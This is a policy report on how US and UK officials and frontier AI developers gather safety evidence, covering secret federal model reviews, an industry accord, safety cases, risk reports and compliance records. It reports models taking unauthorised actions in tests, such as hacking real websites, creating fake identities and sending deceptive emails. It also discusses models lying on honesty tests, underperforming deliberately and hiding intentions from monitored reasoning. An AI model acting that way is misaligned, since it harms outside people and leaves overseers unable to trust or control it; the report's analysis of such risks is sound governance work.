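Officials have mostly asked for the model itself. The states collect documents in which a company describes its own tests, whereas the June order lets federal officials run their own. Those tests could be much stronger evidence, because a company cannot make its results look better than they are if someone else runs the test.

The administration finished its voluntary framework in early August and presented it to the leading companies at the White House, but it does not plan to publish the document. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). Officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were as close to launch-ready as possible, presumably because an early version can behave differently from the one customers get. Officials from across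 the administration would then examine the model in a high-security environment and log all access in detail.

The framework would reportedly also limit company staff's access to the model during the review, restricting internal deployment for up to a month. For internal use, the three state laws only require large developers to manage the risks and report on them.

The administration has not published the capability thresholds, the tests, the list of trusted partners or what a company must submit with its model. It is also unclear what result would lead officials to object. The framework reportedly covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities that present national security risks, but Nolan's source said nobody had clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". In October, Conner (2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown in *The Many Open Questions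 About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, an article on the legal site Lawfare.

The known requests concern what a model can do, especially in hacking, and how well its safeguards work. The order does not cover how a company makes release decisions or whether its staff follow its published safety framework. An official could therefore finish a 30-day review knowing a lot about the model but very little about how the company would handle its next release.

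### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Conner argues that no single step created a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. OpenAI could lawfully have refused the request about GPT-5.6. But it had just seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market, so the request carried an implied threat.

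Some people on the right agree. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) recalls its author's warning in early June that the order really set up an involuntary preapproval regime, and says that month's events proved the warning correct. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that officials were "concocting" a de facto licensing regime behind closed doors.

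The administration says the programme is voluntary and can cite section 3(c) of its own order. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them when the accord came out in September. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI also described its limited release as voluntary, in contrast to what happened to Anthropic.

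The administration's view describes the law more accurately, since no rule forbids a developer to release a model without approval, but Conner's better describes what happened in June and July, when OpenAI dropped its plan for an open launch at the government's request and waited for clearance. A normal licensing system, however, also gives the applicant a published standard, a formal decision and some way to appeal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the June action the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the model was already in use. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, similarly argued that the order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. This evidence covers only two companies in one month, and the secrecy makes it hard to know whether later releases have followed the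 same pattern.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Over the summer, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The White House's later statement names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, instead of xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the EU's Code but are not among the six.

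The accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they agreed.

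| What the accord commits each company to | Step agreed in December | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust internal controls" to monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment, in areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to ensure that models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways" | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
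| | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" and to see that the company fixes any problems | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| "An independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended" | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
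| An "independent committee of the board of directors" to oversee the work, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and see that the company fixes any problems | Aim to hold a committee meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Unlike the June order, the accord is about how a company runs itself. That makes it a useful complement, at least on paper.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing", according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". Semafor described it as nonbinding in its report on the December deadlines, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

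### What the accord leaves open

The largest gap is the standard that auditors will apply. They are to assess whether controls are "operating as intended", but a weak control can meet that standard. Suppose a company's monitoring system flags a model only after the model has tried 50 times to reach an outside server. An auditor could confirm that the system reliably raises an alarm at the fiftieth attempt and pass it without asking whether the alarm should have come at the first.

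The timetable makes this worse, because companies must hire their auditors by the end of December but have until the end of January to put in place minimum standards for the controls those auditors will examine. The standards are "internal", so each company may write its own. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and a common standard could emerge from those meetings.

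Even the auditor's task is somewhat unclear. The accord calls for a check on the company's controls. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, describes the companies hiring an auditor "to monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing the models. The accord also does not define what makes an auditor independent.

Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract, then receive its first report a year later. The report would go to a committee of the company's board. None of the four commitments requires a company to publish its findings or send them to the government, so a policymaker would learn the results only if the company chose to share them.

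The accord also sets no penalty for missing a deadline. It says that turning the measures into laws or regulations may eventually make sense, which is at most a mild threat. The White House can punish a company by less formal means, as it did Anthropic, but it has not tied any of those means to the accord.

On 1 January, anyone will be able to ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. A name alone would be weak evidence of safety, since the auditor might be lenient, but a refusal to answer would be more informative, because the companies have publicly promised to have an auditor by then.

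### Three bills before Congress

Congress could replace these arrangements with legal duties. In December 2026 it had three main proposals before it, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of frontier models, but they differ in how much evidence the government would get.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would subject models to evaluation but set no binding federal safety standards, so officials would get test results without a fixed legal standard to compare them with. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, so the developer's evidence would have to satisfy the regulator first, as a drug company's does. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, where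 they could observe a developer's work directly and depend less on what it chose to send them.

### Voluntary access in the United Kingdom

Britain has no law that obliges developers to hand over their models before release, so its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, relies on their consent. It has still obtained deep access. In July it tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key cyber safeguards turned off. Nolan reports that the institute disclosed 19 unauthorised actions by the models against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The actions included creating fake identities on the coding site GitHub and sending deceptive emails.

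Voluntary access can therefore produce public findings that embarrass a developer. But the British arrangement is weak because a developer can refuse access next time. The institute also depends on decisions made in Washington. The June directive barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two models, which, taken literally, included the British government's testers. Conner says it is also unclear whether the American framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments.

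### How informal demands compare with legal ones

Informal demands work much faster than laws. Commerce's letter took two models off the market the day it arrived, and the accord's signatories are due to have auditors three months after signing. The law Illinois's governor signed in July 2026 does not require audits until 2028, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. These delays matter because a developer may release several new models in that time. But laws are slow mainly to take effect. Once New York's is in force, developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, without any negotiation beforehand.

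Informal demands are also far less predictable. A company with, say, six weeks to test a model before launch can choose sensibly between measuring how well it can hack and looking for jailbreaks only if it knows what officials will care about. Anthropic had done extensive jailbreak testing and found no method that worked broadly, but it still had to withdraw the model from all its customers over what it called a narrow jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases, but its statement supported giving the government power to block unsafe models through a statutory process based on technical facts.

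It is reasonable to keep the questions in a cyber test secret, and perhaps the exact threshold, because developers could train their models to do well on a published test and a detailed threshold might tell attackers which capabilities to look for. The case for hiding the procedure is much weaker. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) makes roughly this distinction. Its signatories, who range from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, accept that officials may need to withhold some parts but want the standards, requirements and structure to be public.

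Equal treatment is harder to judge because so little is public. The government restricted Anthropic's models by legal order after their release, but asked OpenAI before release to limit GPT-5.6. This could reflect a difference in risk, or officials may have learned from the first case. But the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over its separate decision to label the company a "supply chain risk". Transformer observed that this made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a company that officials disliked. A government that chooses which firms get a model early also gives those firms a commercial advantage.

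Smaller developers have a different complaint. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and some companies that develop them worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" closed models. The state laws also treat companies differently, but by computing power and revenue, which a company can check for itself.

The public learns least from informal demands. Commerce's letter to Anthropic was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later. The August framework is still secret, and as the coalition noted in its letter, Congress needs to see it to write a law on the same subject. A model that passes a secret review may well be safe, but legislators who cannot see the test have little more to go on than the company's word. Legal duties do not make everything public either. The states keep developers' internal-use summaries confidential,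 but anyone can read in the statute what a developer must send, to whom and how often.

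## How a developer turns internal safety work into written evidence

Most of the evidence that governments receive starts as ordinary work inside a developer, such as running a test, building a filter or arguing about whether to launch. Outsiders learn about this work mainly from documents, including safety frameworks, system cards and, more recently, risk reports, which Anthropic has published regularly since February 2026. In a risk report, a company covers all its important models as of a given date and argues that the overall risk is at a certain level.

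### From a named threat to a published document

Developers follow roughly the same steps. The non-profit evaluator METR (2025) drew up a template, mainly from the EU's Code, that starts with identifying risks, then moves to analysing them, deciding whether they are acceptable and choosing safeguards. Each step should leave a record that an outsider could inspect later.

A developer begins by describing who could cause harm, what stops them now and how a model would help them. The record should include threats the company considered and dropped, because nobody is likely to test for those. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts a capability on its main tracking list only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with older tools, and either immediate or irremediable. A serious danger may therefore miss that list just because nobody knows how to measure it yet, although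 OpenAI keeps a second list of such capabilities for research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (ones that pursue goals their developer did not intend) and automated research, but none for hacking. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the company's August report therefore gave hacking no chapter or rating, even though hacking led to more of the report's changes than anything else.

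Next the company sets a capability threshold, a description of what a model would have to be able to do before the threat became serious. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Because the comparison date is fixed, OpenAI can't say its model adds little on the grounds that a rival's is already just as dangerous.

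A developer should keep a dated record of the threshold's wording, including every earlier version. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and published a marked-up copy showing the changes (Anthropic, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, worries that the new wording covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, when there may be other routes to a weapon. Outsiders can at least see that the threshold changed and ask whether a new model was about to cross it.

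When the company tests the model, it should record the exact version, the tools the model had, the number of attempts, the scores and any tests that malfunctioned. A low score may reflect the test conditions as much as the model, so OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they had.

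Developers need to record whom each safeguard covers and from what date. In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But until April 2026 the filters did not run on chats with the company's contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Throughout those eleven months, Anthropic could have truthfully stated that it used such filters, and an official who read the statement would probably have assumed that they covered everyone.

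The company then has to test the safeguards. It should record how many people tried to defeat them, for how long, what they knew about the system and which methods worked. If nobody gets past a filter in ten hours of trying, that is weak evidence that it works, but the same result after a thousand hours is much better.

The useful record of an approval is a dated note of who decided, what they had read and who disagreed. The published frameworks mostly specify who may decide. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leaders accept or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide, but they need explicit approval from the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust if their case depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models already make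 the world risky. An official would learn more from a count of how often leaders have overruled their advisers than from these rules.

Finally, the company publishes a version, ideally with a change log and visible redactions. OpenAI (2026), for example, records in the dated log of its GPT-6 Astra system card that it updated some of its alignment tests almost three weeks after launch. Without the log, a reader could not tell which results the company had when it decided to release the model.

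Astra shows how an official can combine these records. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical", its highest threshold for hacking. The company had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, confirmed that Astra met the threshold and described stronger protections. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. An official who has read these three public documents can therefore request the standard, the date OpenAI settled it, and a record of what happened to development in the meantime.

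### What three developers disclose and leave out

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls the thresholds "critical capability levels". The table compares the framework with the voluntary policies of Anthropic and OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version compared | July 2026 | April 2025 | September 2025 |
| Main threats with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned models; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; harmful manipulation; automated AI research |
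| Who approves | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes also the board and trust | Company leaders, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Internal governance bodies |
| Where the reasoning appears | Risk report every three to six months | System card at each launch | Safety case reviewed inside the company |

Anthropic discloses the most about its reasoning. In its risk reports, it rates each threat, explains the argument behind the rating and says whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks. The reports also cover some models that won't be released, which launch documents alone would leave out. For example, the August 2026 report described "Model 2", which was somewhat more capable than Anthropic's best released model at the time and which the company intends to use only internally.

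This breadth makes the report less timely. Anthropic published it on 14 August, and it covered events up to 15 July. The risk report also does not rate hacking, so officials who need to know about that must look elsewhere. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 contains hacking results, and it refers readers back to the August report for Anthropic's view of misalignment.

OpenAI's documents are easier to use for a decision about a particular model. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) states near the top that the company treats all three models in the family as High in hacking and in biology and chemistry, and that none reaches High in self-improvement. A reader can look up what High means and which safeguards it requires. OpenAI says it has fixed in advance the test scores that suggest a model has reached a threshold, but its governance framework does not give them. The framework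 also lists harmful manipulation as a severe risk but defines no tiers for it, explaining that OpenAI's approach is still exploratory.

Google's framework requires the company to review a safety case before externally launching a model that has reached a critical capability level. The requirement is demanding as written, but the framework does not commit Google to publishing the safety case, so outsiders have to rely on whatever summary the company releases.

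Very few developers commit in advance to a numerical limit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* identifies xAI and Magic, a coding company, as exceptions whose policies rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. The main advantage of this approach is that anyone can check whether a model scored above a published limit. But the benchmark, like a threshold written into law, may turn out to measure the wrong thing. Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in advance which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it asks for "a strong argument" instead. This is probably realistic, but it means policymakers have to judge an argument rather than check a score, and few government offices have staff who can do that.

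### Why some companies keep two documents

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy and a separate compliance framework. In December 2025, just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a statement of what the company considered best practice. OpenAI (2026) made a similar split in May. It described its Preparedness Framework as the foundation and its new Frontier Governance Framework as applying parts of that foundation to specific legal duties.

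One reason is that the law and the companies define the danger differently. OpenAI's voluntary policy concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but its compliance framework has to start from the statutory figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. Anthropic's voluntary policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves the statutory definitions to its compliance documents. Those documents also cover hacking, for which the voluntary policy has no threshold.

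The other reason is that a voluntary policy is easier to revise, because changing it is less likely to bring a lawsuit. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026, and the first was a complete rewrite. Earlier versions had committed the company to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever its competitors did. In the rewrite, Anthropic separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to do the latter alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute on AI governance, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments it won't follow.

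The disadvantage is that the strongest promises can end up in documents that no regulator can enforce. OpenAI's two documents describe the highest level of hacking capability in almost the same words. The voluntary policy says that if a model reaches that level, OpenAI will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The compliance framework has no such rule and says only that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. California's attorney general can sue over the compliance framework, because OpenAI has named it as the framework the statute requires, but would probably find it much harder to sue over the promise to halt.

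A policymaker should therefore check whether the compliance framework repeats each commitment in the voluntary policy. Where it doesn't, the company has reserved the right to change or drop the commitment. The company may have a good reason for that, and the policymaker can ask for it.

### What a safety case contains

A framework describes what a company will do, and a system card describes what it found. A company can write both without explaining why its findings show that the system is safe. A safety case explains this through a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions.

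Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and military aircraft wrote safety cases long before anyone applied them to AI. Two papers from 2024 applied the idea to frontier models. *Safety Cases*, by Clymer and colleagues, describes four ways a developer could argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe: the model is unable to, the controls around it would prevent it, it would not try even though it could, or AI advisers with a good record have judged it safe. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through these arguments as models improved, because a claim of inability eventually stops being true. *Safety cases for frontier AI*, by Buhl and colleagues, sets out what a safety case should contain and how companies and regulators could use it.

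The top claim states what the developer wants the reader to believe. It has to name the system, its users and the conditions, since "our model is safe" cannot be tested. Sub-claims break the top claim into parts small enough to check. The argument explains why the top claim follows if all the sub-claims hold. Evidence, such as test results or access logs, supports each sub-claim. Assumptions are claims the developer relies on but has not shown to be true. Finally, the case lists the events that make it lapse, after which nobody should rely on it until the developer has revised it.

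To give an example with invented figures, a developer's top claim might be that, for the next six months, version 3 of its model, as sold through the company's website, will not materially help a novice carry out a cyberattack that does more than $1 million of damage. The developer defines a novice as someone who can program a little but has no security training, and material help as raising novices' success rate on a set of test tasks by more than five percentage points.

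Four sub-claims could support this:

1. The test tasks represent the steps that currently stop novices from carrying out such attacks.
2. Novices who have the model succeed at these tasks at most five points more often than novices who don't.
3. The novices in the test got as much out of the model as novices outside could.
4. The model on sale is no more capable than the one in the test.

The argument is that a model which barely helps with the hard steps, even when people use it well, cannot make much difference to the whole attack. This argument depends on all four sub-claims. If the company later connected the model to a new hacking tool, sub-claim 4 would no longer be true, and the test would no longer be evidence about the product customers have.

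For sub-claim 1, the evidence could be outside security specialists' review of past attacks. For sub-claim 3, the company could show that it gave participants training and plenty of time, and turned off the model's refusals. For sub-claim 4, it could supply version logs. Sub-claim 2 needs a trial, in which the number of participants matters a great deal.

Suppose the company recruits 200 novices and gives half of them the model. Four of the 100 without it complete the tasks, and six of the 100 with it. The difference is two points, comfortably below the limit of five. But with groups this small, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true differences reasonably compatible with the result) is roughly

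2 ± 1.96 × √(4 × 96/100 + 6 × 94/100) ≈ 2 ± 6 points

so the model could plausibly be adding as much as eight points. The trial has not established the sub-claim. With 1,000 people in each group and the same success rates, the range would shrink to between about 0 and 4 points, and it would. A company that reported only "no significant difference" from the small trial would be telling the truth and giving its readers the wrong impression.

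The case also assumes that the volunteers resemble real attackers, that the model did not deliberately underperform in the test, and that nobody has stolen its weights. The case lapses after six months. It should lapse sooner if the company retrains the model or gives it new tools, if researchers find a way to make the model much more capable, or if a novice uses the model in a real attack.

A developer probably could not make this argument for the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI itself treats GPT-5.6 as High in hacking and GPT-6 Astra as Critical. The developer would have to concede that the model could help and argue that safeguards prevent novices from getting that help. The evidence for sub-claim 2 would then come from people attacking the safeguards, and the case would no longer hold once someone found a reliable way around them, which could happen the day after launch.

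### How developers' risk reports have used the idea

Anthropic tried the format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's deployed models might, of their own accord, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. It concluded that the risk was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR.

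Anthropic's policy at the time required a full argument about misalignment once a model could automate much of AI research. In February 2026 the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It wrote a sabotage risk report anyway. This was sensible because nobody could measure the threshold well, and a written argument is useful whether or not a model has crossed it.

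Later that month, the new version of the policy required regular risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) set out its argument about sabotage as numbered claims with sub-claims. A report on Claude Mythos Preview followed, in which Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". By August the report was 186 pages long and had raised the rating for misalignment from very low to low.

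The August argument combines several of the types that Clymer and colleagues described. Its argument from inability is that the models are unlikely to be good at concealing what they do. Its argument that the models would not try to cause harm is that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely. Its argument from control is that Anthropic would probably catch and limit most of the harm if they did try.

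Laying out the claims this way helps critics find the weak points. According to thezvi, the report acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if the models were good at concealment, so an official with one day to review the document should spend most of it on the claim that they are not. thezvi also disputes that Anthropic's list of eight ways a model could do serious harm is sufficient, because preparing for eight dangers teaches a company little about how it would handle a ninth. Finally, thezvi contrasts Anthropic's confidence that it would notice misbehaviour with its own disclosure that models in one evaluation had unintended internet access 141,006 times. Three of these cases involved hacking real websites, and Anthropic discovered the problem only in a later review prompted by events at OpenAI.

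*Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a reader's reconstruction of the argument, notes that Anthropic formalised the document's case on misalignment much more than its cases on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons. The gap in the contractors' filters falls under the weapons case, so a reader has fewer numbered claims to test the gap against.

OpenAI has adopted a narrower version. Its governance framework says the company documents a justification for accepting a model's risks, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. The EU's Code requires its signatories to document this justification, so the AI Office should receive it, while the public gets the system card.

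### What makes a report informative

A policymaker can judge a report partly by asking whether a careless company could have written the same thing. Almost any company could write that it "conducted extensive testing with leading experts", but far fewer could name the test, describe how they ran it and specify the model version, because another laboratory might repeat the test and get a different result.

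A report should also say how many attempts the testers made. If they make 100 independent attempts to get past a filter and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would get through about 300 times. After 3,000 failed attempts, the plausible maximum drops to about 0.1%. Those estimates hold only if real attackers are no more skilled than the testers, so the report should also say who the testers were.

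An informative report also states how uncertain its conclusions are and why. In August Anthropic kept its rating for automated research at "low", but rud.is observed that the company's best tests had become too easy to measure further progress. That is a reason to put less weight on the rating. The ratings themselves are less helpful, because "low" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, and officials cannot compare one company's "low" with another's.

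Reports should include failed tests, whether the model did something alarming or the equipment broke. A company that runs 20 tests and publishes only the 15 reassuring ones has told its readers very little, even if every result is accurate. Listing the tests beforehand would make omissions much easier to spot.

The most persuasive passages in a safety report are often the ones that make the company look bad. Anthropic's August report contains several that the company did not have to publish, according to thezvi. In one, Anthropic disclosed that its training had put considerable grading pressure on the reasoning that models write before they answer. A model graded this way could learn to leave bad intentions out of its reasoning and still act on them, so someone who read only the reasoning might wrongly conclude that training had solved the problem.

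This disclosure is valuable because it weakens a kind of evidence that Anthropic relies on. As thezvi notes, the report's argument about concealment depends on the assumption that the company detects misalignment mainly by reading its models' reasoning. Any official who receives a safety case based on such monitoring can now ask whether the developer ever graded the model on its written reasoning.

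Disclosures like this show that a company was willing to publish a particular fault, but they can't show that it published the worst one. thezvi thought moderately better of Anthropic after reading the August report, on the condition that the company was not silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers can't verify from the report.

### The danger of one-sided argument

The main objection to safety cases is that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away the rest. In the classic example, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for that type of aircraft with the Ministry of Defence about a year and a half earlier.

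Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that probably caused the fire. The people who wrote it treated the work as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left unresolved about 40% of the hazards they had identified. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short and easy to understand.

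AI developers risk the same failure, and their risk is probably greater. They write their safety cases under commercial pressure, often within weeks of a launch, and they have far less than 30 years of experience with any model. The documents are also long, and a reader can miss an unsupported assumption in 186 pages as easily as the Ministry did in the Nimrod's files.

A company or regulator can build challenges to the safety argument into its review process. Clymer and colleagues recommended that regulators consider a risk case alongside each safety case, arguing that the system is too dangerous to deploy. The decision-maker would then hear both sides. Anthropic has taken some steps in this direction. Its policy promises significant effort on investigating "the case for risk", and it gives unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, who can object. When METR (2026) reviewed the Opus 4.6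 report, it received five passages that the public version left out, so it could check some of the argument that other readers had to take on trust.

The Nimrod case also shows how this reply can fail. Haddon-Cave found that the project's independent adviser, QinetiQ, had been far too compliant and had endorsed work it had not properly examined. A reviewer is useful only with access to the evidence, enough time to study it and the freedom to publish a disagreement. Under Anthropic's policy, outside reviewers get most of this, but a full review is compulsory only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and contains redactions that keep the public from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any other time, but it did not ask for one of the August report, in which Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk.

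## How well developers have kept their published safety commitments

Officials can best predict whether a developer will follow its framework from how well companies kept earlier promises. That record is short, because frontier developers began making formal safety promises to governments only in 2023. It is also hard to interpret, because outsiders mostly see what the companies choose to publish.

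### The precedent in the chemical industry

Chemical companies tried self-regulation earlier. In 1989, five years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people, their main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice for its members. At first the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for ignoring the code.

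*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, adjusting for plant size and industry. It found that dirtier firms were more likely to join, and that members improved more slowly than non-members. Some firms apparently benefited from the programme's reputation without doing much to reduce their emissions.

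King and Lenox could use emissions reports that US law required from the plants, and they could compare firms in the programme with many similar firms outside it. Nobody studying AI developers has either advantage, and studies of AI companies mostly score documents.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which included testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on safety. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 companies on what they had published by the end of 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, and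 the whole group then settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic got 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government. On protecting model weights the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The results section gives 22.9%, but the scores it reports for individual companies work out at 17%.)

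A zero means only that the scorers found too little public evidence that a company had kept a commitment. The companies had never promised to publish such evidence for seven of the eight commitments, and a company has good reason not to describe exactly how it guards its model weights. Some high marks are no more reliable. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-made sound and images, but many had no models that produced either.

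The study also doesn't show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69% and those that signed in September averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the commitments better. The researchers, who are academics at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, argue that a company making a public promise should publish evidence that outsiders can verify, and their scoring method rewards companies that do.

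### Two indices of current practice

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, partly through a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

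The experts could weight the indicators however they liked. The institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of B and D. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are true. The grades also measure how good the experts think a company's practices are, so a company that promised very little could fail even if it kept every commitment.

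The institute takes part in the debate. It gives credit for answering its own survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable. If the experts weighted everything equally, those two indicators would make up only about 3% of the overall grade. The choice of areas to grade affects the result more, since a sixth of the grade is for preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, and no company got better than a D+ in that area. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation and has publicly criticised OpenAI's compliance with its own framework.

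The Foundation Model Transparency Index, published since 2023 by academics led from Stanford, uses 100 indicators to measure how much developers disclose about how they built a model, what it can do and how people use it. In the December 2025 edition the average score was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The average fell partly because the researchers changed the indicators and added several secretive companies. Some of them also worked on the White House study, so the two aren't fully independent.

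IBM got only 53% in the White House study, so a company can be very open and still have little evidence of keeping particular safety promises. The White House study and the *AI Safety Index* agree more closely, since both put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the top three. An official can have some confidence in that ranking, but less in any single score.

### The Midas Project's list of failures

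The Midas Project, a watchdog group, records policies that AI companies have changed or broken. It thinks companies should not write the standards they are judged by. Because the group looks for failures, its list can't show how often companies keep their promises. But each case is based on dated public documents that a sceptic can look up.

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that xAI published a framework in August 2025 barring it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI said the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time, just under the limit.

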